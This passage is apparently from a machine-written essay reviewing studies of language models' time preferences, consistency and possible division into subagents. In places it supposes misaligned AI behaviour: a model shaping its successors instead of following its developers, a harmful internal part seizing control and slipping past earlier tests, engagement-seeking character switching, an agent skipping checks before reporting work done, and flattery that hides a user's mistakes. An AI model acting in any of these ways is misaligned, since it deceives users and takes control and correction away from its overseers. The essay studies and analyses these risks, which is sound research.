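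Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had agents running on Claude Opus 5 improve a program while following short statements of values. Agents told to prefer bold changes did better than agents with no stated values, and agents told to be conservative did worse. When the agents could revise their values, the bold agents' advantage and the conservative agents' disadvantage both shrank. This is some evidence that a model's own tendencies make different instructions converge, but the experimenters had supplied these values as text.

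Models might also influence their successors, since they already help generate training data and evaluate new versions. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out that a model might count its successor as another self, and so have a reason to reproduce itself instead of following its developers' requirements. Like the day-7 self, it would be determining its successor's preferences.

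### What division would change for risk

Division could make an AI system safer if some of its parts oppose harmful plans, but it protects better against long conspiracies than against sudden acts. Suppose a harmful part wins control 95 times out of 100, and a secret plan needs it to win 100 times in a row. If each contest is independent, the plan succeeds only about 0.6 per cent of the time. But if another harmful part wins just 5 times out of 100 and can do lasting damage in one step, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of winning at least once in 100 contests. Schelling made the same point about people, whose wayward self needs to win control only occasionally.

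Division would also make a system harder to predict. In the router view, a developer might train a system to keep users engaged, and the system might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. No character would have engagement as a goal, so a developer who examined each one would miss it. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple, so its effective goal should be easy to guess from the training, which limits the danger.

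It could be worse still if one part won the struggle for control. A part that wins once may use its position to weaken the others before the next contest. Kulveit observes that some people live under something like an "internal dictatorship", which suppresses many of their motives, while others try to make their motives cooperate. In an AI system that could edit itself, such a takeover might be quick and permanent. Tests run beforehand would have measured the coalition of parts, and might reveal little about the part that took over.

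Developers can try to settle the matter earlier by training a model towards one good character. Marks and colleagues see Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which sets out a character and its values, partly as an attempt to do this. A possible drawback is that, in Lee and colleagues' model, bringing out a benevolent character, Luigi, also produces a hostile counterpart, Waluigi. They prove that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than strengthening Luigi alone. The proof covers only small changes to the system, and the method requires developers to produce the hostile character on purpose.

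## What tests show about consistency and division in language models

Researchers have begun to offer language models the same choices between sooner and later rewards that psychologists offer people. The models receive no money, so their answers show only which option they pick in a hypothetical choice. Many of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, already have successors.

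### Discount curves

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, which gave them a discount curve. GPT-4o's curve was close to hyperbolic, and an exponential curve fitted it badly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size. The results cover only models whose answers gave a consistent curve.

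Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of a discount curve doesn't determine how much weight the future gets. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month values 1,000 dollars in five years at 16 dollars today, while an exponential discounter who takes off 2 per cent a month values it at 298 dollars.

A psychology preprint, *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, reports by contrast that models discount exponentially. Its models still reacted to wording much as people do, for example by being more patient about larger sums. The preprint attributes this patience to how models represent words, with large amounts of money lying closer than small ones to words about delay and the future. If so, a model may wait for 10,000 dollars partly because the number is associated with waiting.

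The two results may differ because the researchers used different models and questions. In people, a hyperbolic curve can also come from misjudging how much a long gap should matter, as Enke and colleagues showed with payments that involved no delay. *EconEvals* (2025) includes a similar check for models. It asks them for their own choices, but it also tells them to follow a stated annual interest rate, so each question has a right answer and any mistake is one of calculation.

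### Patient on one test, impatient on another

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger one later. The table compares the models' estimated discount rates (k, per day) with figures for people from a 1999 study.

| Who answered | k | Days for money to lose half its value |
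|---|---|---|
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 40 |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B, told to answer as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 244 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues summarise this as discount rates 3 to 8 times lower than people's. The factor of 3 comes from the model playing a heroin user, and models with no role have rates 5 to 8 times lower.

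They then tried a second method on the two Qwen3 models, small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each question they varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched. Across the questions where Qwen3-4B had a switching point, its median k was 0.018. By this measure it was less patient than people, though it had appeared five times as patient on the questionnaire. Qwen3-8B had a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions.

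Asking the models to reason first did not make them more consistent. Qwen3-4B chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week and gave inflation as a reason. Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for the same 54 dollars it could have had at once, because the delay "might help with impulse control". Qwen3-4B also refused 924 dollars later but accepted 925, though both times it gave nearly the same argument for taking the money today. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these models have no stable preference behind their answers. The conclusion may not hold for larger models, since the team used the second method only on these two.

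*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve study, found a similar weakness in a task with several steps. Models played a job seeker who receives one wage offer at a time and either accepts it or waits for another, which shows how patient the model is. Suppose the job seeker earns nothing while waiting and each month is equally likely to be offered 50 or 100 a month for life. Someone with a monthly δ above 2/3 should turn down 50 and wait for 100, and someone with a lower δ should accept 50. If a model turns down 50 in one round and accepts 45 in the next, no value of δ explains both answers. The models' choices in this task fitted a consistent set of preferences less often than their choices about dividing money with another player.

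Instructions also change how patient a model appears. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt encouraged them to think of the future. A discount rate measured under one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's choices under another.

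### Meeting a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could match a choice to a deadline. Each model answered 960 questions offering either 20,000 dollars in six months or 100,000 to 500,000 dollars in ten years. If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the smaller sum arrives in time. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a few other leading models chose it 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Most small open models did so less than half the time. One small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 50 per cent because it nearly always picked whichever option came first.

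The researchers think the Claude models passed by using a cutoff, taking the smaller sum whenever the deadline was under ten years. But the larger sum always took ten years to arrive, so the cutoff is the correct rule in this test. If the larger sum arrived after four years in some questions, the answers would show whether a model was comparing the deadline with the arrival date or using a fixed ten-year cutoff.

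Without a deadline, the order of the options mattered even for some strong models.

| Model | Chose the larger, later sum when it came second | When it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 per cent | 17 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 per cent | 92 per cent |

Averaging over both orders would make Sonnet 4.6 look moderately patient, though it did not show moderate patience in either order. In this table, only Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had something like a preference for waiting.

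### Changing one's mind as a language model

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked models released between 2022 and 2024 the classic reversal question, a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. They put the immediate and 30-day versions in one prompt and ran it 100 times per model. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed their preference as people typically do every time, Llama 3 70B did so 93 times, and GPT-4 never did. Newer models have replaced all four. Such uniform answers may only mean that each model had a fixed response to a famous question that was probably in its training text.

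In people, a discount curve or preference reversal measured in one session is weak evidence of a later change of mind, because people themselves change before the day comes, as Halevy's students did. By contrast, a language model's weights normally stay the same after release, so in a new conversation a month later, with no record of the first, it will answer the "now or tomorrow" question much as it does today. Claude 3 Opus would therefore have planned to wait for the 110 dollars but taken the 100 when the time came.

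But that second conversation would contain no plan for the model to abandon. An AI system doing a long task can usually still read its earlier plan, much as a person remembers a resolution. A useful test would check whether the system keeps to that plan, which a questionnaire doesn't do.

In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran 19,200 trials of a version of the marshmallow test with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. Every simulated minute, the model said whether it would wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating earned it 1 point and ended the trial, while waiting the full 20 minutes earned it 2.

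The model ate at once in 12.5 per cent of trials and at some point in 24.1 per cent, so in about 12 per cent it waited for a while and then gave in. Present bias does not predict these late lapses. The 1 point is available immediately in every minute, while the 2 points keep getting closer, so a hyperbolic or β–δ chooser who finds waiting worthwhile in the first minute should find it even more worthwhile in the tenth. Chance could explain the lapses, because a model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes pick the wrong ones, and an average risk of less than 1 per cent a minute is enough to produce this many.

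The agents seem to have given in mostly because of the roles that Manakina and colleagues assigned them. The researchers told many of the simulated agents that they were children, adults or old people, and that they craved, liked or felt neutral about sweets. In any minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for a "child" as for an "adult". When the researchers removed both kinds of role, nearly all the agents waited to the end. The agents also gave in more when they could see what others were doing, and when they had to question themselves every minute rather than only when they chose to.

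One model can therefore behave very patiently or very impatiently depending on the character it plays. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that a model has many personas available to it. The result doesn't show division within a persona, because each agent had one role throughout. To test for that, researchers would need to give a single agent reasons to be both the child and the adult, and see whether it switched between them.

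### Knowing better

A model can also act against something it reports correctly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid, pick up a key and reach a goal behind a locked door. It made 3,194 moves in 200 runs. In three of the failures they examined, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

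This looks like akrasia, but Ben judged that he should refuse the cake while he was eating it. The model gave its report in a separate run, so it may not have used that knowledge when it chose the move. It is closer to Aristotle's akratic, who has knowledge without using it, though a wall, unlike cake, isn't tempting.

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure the gap across all the moves. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's position and other facts from its internal activity, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They calculated how much value each move gave up compared with the best move, given what the model seemed to believe. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.27 after it had reasoned. But the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of moves in unfamiliar positions before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared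 with about 25 per cent for guessing among the four directions, so much of the gap could be error in those estimates. The researchers say that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

### Arguments inside the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, both since superseded, reason better because their text imitates a conversation between several points of view. In one training experiment, models rewarded only for accurate answers began to write more conversationally without being told to. In another, models first trained on reasoning written as dialogue improved much faster than models first trained on monologue.

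The experiments support the claim that arguing with oneself in writing is useful. They are weak evidence for subagents, because the same weights generate every side of the argument and every side is trying to find the right answer. Subagents would also have goals that persist from one task to the next, whereas the voices in a chain of thought need only disagree about how to solve the current problem.

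The model may also make its choice before the written argument states it. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and made it name a move. Its preferred move changed about six times on average and then settled, typically halfway through the text. In 753 decisions the text also contained a clear commitment to a move, and in nearly all of them the preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. A debate in the second half of such a text would not have affected the move.

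The first half seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, the model named a move that matched the new reasoning. The text therefore influences the choice, at least until the choice settles. These results come from one small model on one kind of puzzle, so they can't show how much a long mathematical argument in a stronger model depends on its internal dialogue.

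### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues approached consistency through mistakes. They ran models many times on the same task and split the error into two parts, using the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 7, so its squared error is 9, all from bias. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time. Its average squared error is also 9, but all from variance, because its average answer is right. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 per cent for the first model and 100 per cent for the second. They compare failures from bias to consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, and failures from variance to industrial accidents.

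In tests, variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned for longer. In a synthetic environment, variance also came to dominate the error as models got larger. These results are a firmer basis for the "hot mess" idea than Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey of opinions because they come from measuring what models do.

Error-incoherence does not measure whether one utility function could explain a model's choices, or whether the model's goals conflict. For example, an assistant that has learned both to be accurate and to please the user may face a conflict between those goals. The table shows that either kind of error can occur with or without such a conflict.

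| | Errors mostly from bias | Errors mostly from variance |
|---|---|---|
| One goal | It pursues the wrong goal every time | It pursues the right goal but makes random slips |
| Two conflicting goals | Pleasing the user always wins | The winner changes from run to run |

Time inconsistency can also go unnoticed because a person's choices on the day may not vary. Someone might plan every week to wait for the 12 units but always take the 5 when the day comes.

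Longer reasoning could raise variance even without competing goals. Each token is chosen partly at random, and early differences can grow. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, a chain of 10 steps goes wrong about 10 per cent of the time and a chain of 100 about 63 per cent. The errors will occur at different steps in different runs, so the answers will vary. To link variance to competing goals, researchers would have to show that the answers fall into a few groups, each serving a recognisable goal.

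### Looking for subagents

Mazeika and colleagues ran a test relevant to Wentworth's committee of vetoes. They had 23 models compare pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. The largest models expressed circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes. The larger models also expressed firmer preferences, and a single utility function predicted their choices better.

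A committee of this kind would also avoid circular preferences, so researchers would need to look for gaps, which are pairs of options that the model doesn't rank. Larger models have firmer preferences, which suggests fewer gaps, but the models had to answer A or B every time and couldn't report one. Researchers could instead find two outcomes that a model chooses equally often, then add ten dollars to one of them. If the model is indifferent, it should now choose that one nearly always. If two members with vetoes are blocking each other, the ten dollars should make little difference. Researchers would also have to vary the order of the options and check the results for each order separately, since a model that always picks the first option looks evenly split when the two orders are combined.

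Lee and colleagues' theory of agent-like parts (ICML 2026) can't be applied to a trained network until someone finds such parts in it.

A better test of consistency over time would have an agent make a plan at the start of a long task. For example, researchers could ask a coding agent whether it will run every check before reporting that the work is done, then several hours later give it a quick way to skip the checks. They would run the task many times and count changes of plan in both directions, including among agents that had planned to skip the checks. Random slips should change plans both ways, while present bias should move agents towards the shortcut, and only once it is within reach. Researchers could also let some agents disable the shortcut in advance, and those that did would be acting like Strotz's sophisticated consumer.

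Finding a subagent would also take evidence from inside the network. Researchers could look, in one set of tasks, for internal activity that pushes a model towards agreeing with the user. They could then test whether that activity predicts when agreement will beat accuracy in quite different tasks, and whether suppressing it makes accuracy win instead. Rios-Sialer and colleagues have done something like the last step for time preference. By adding a fixed pattern to the activity in one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, they multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. But a pattern that shifts answers need not have a goal. If the part that favours agreement were a subagent, it should find another way to agree when its usual one is blocked. If praise were forbidden, for example, it might leave out the user's mistakes.
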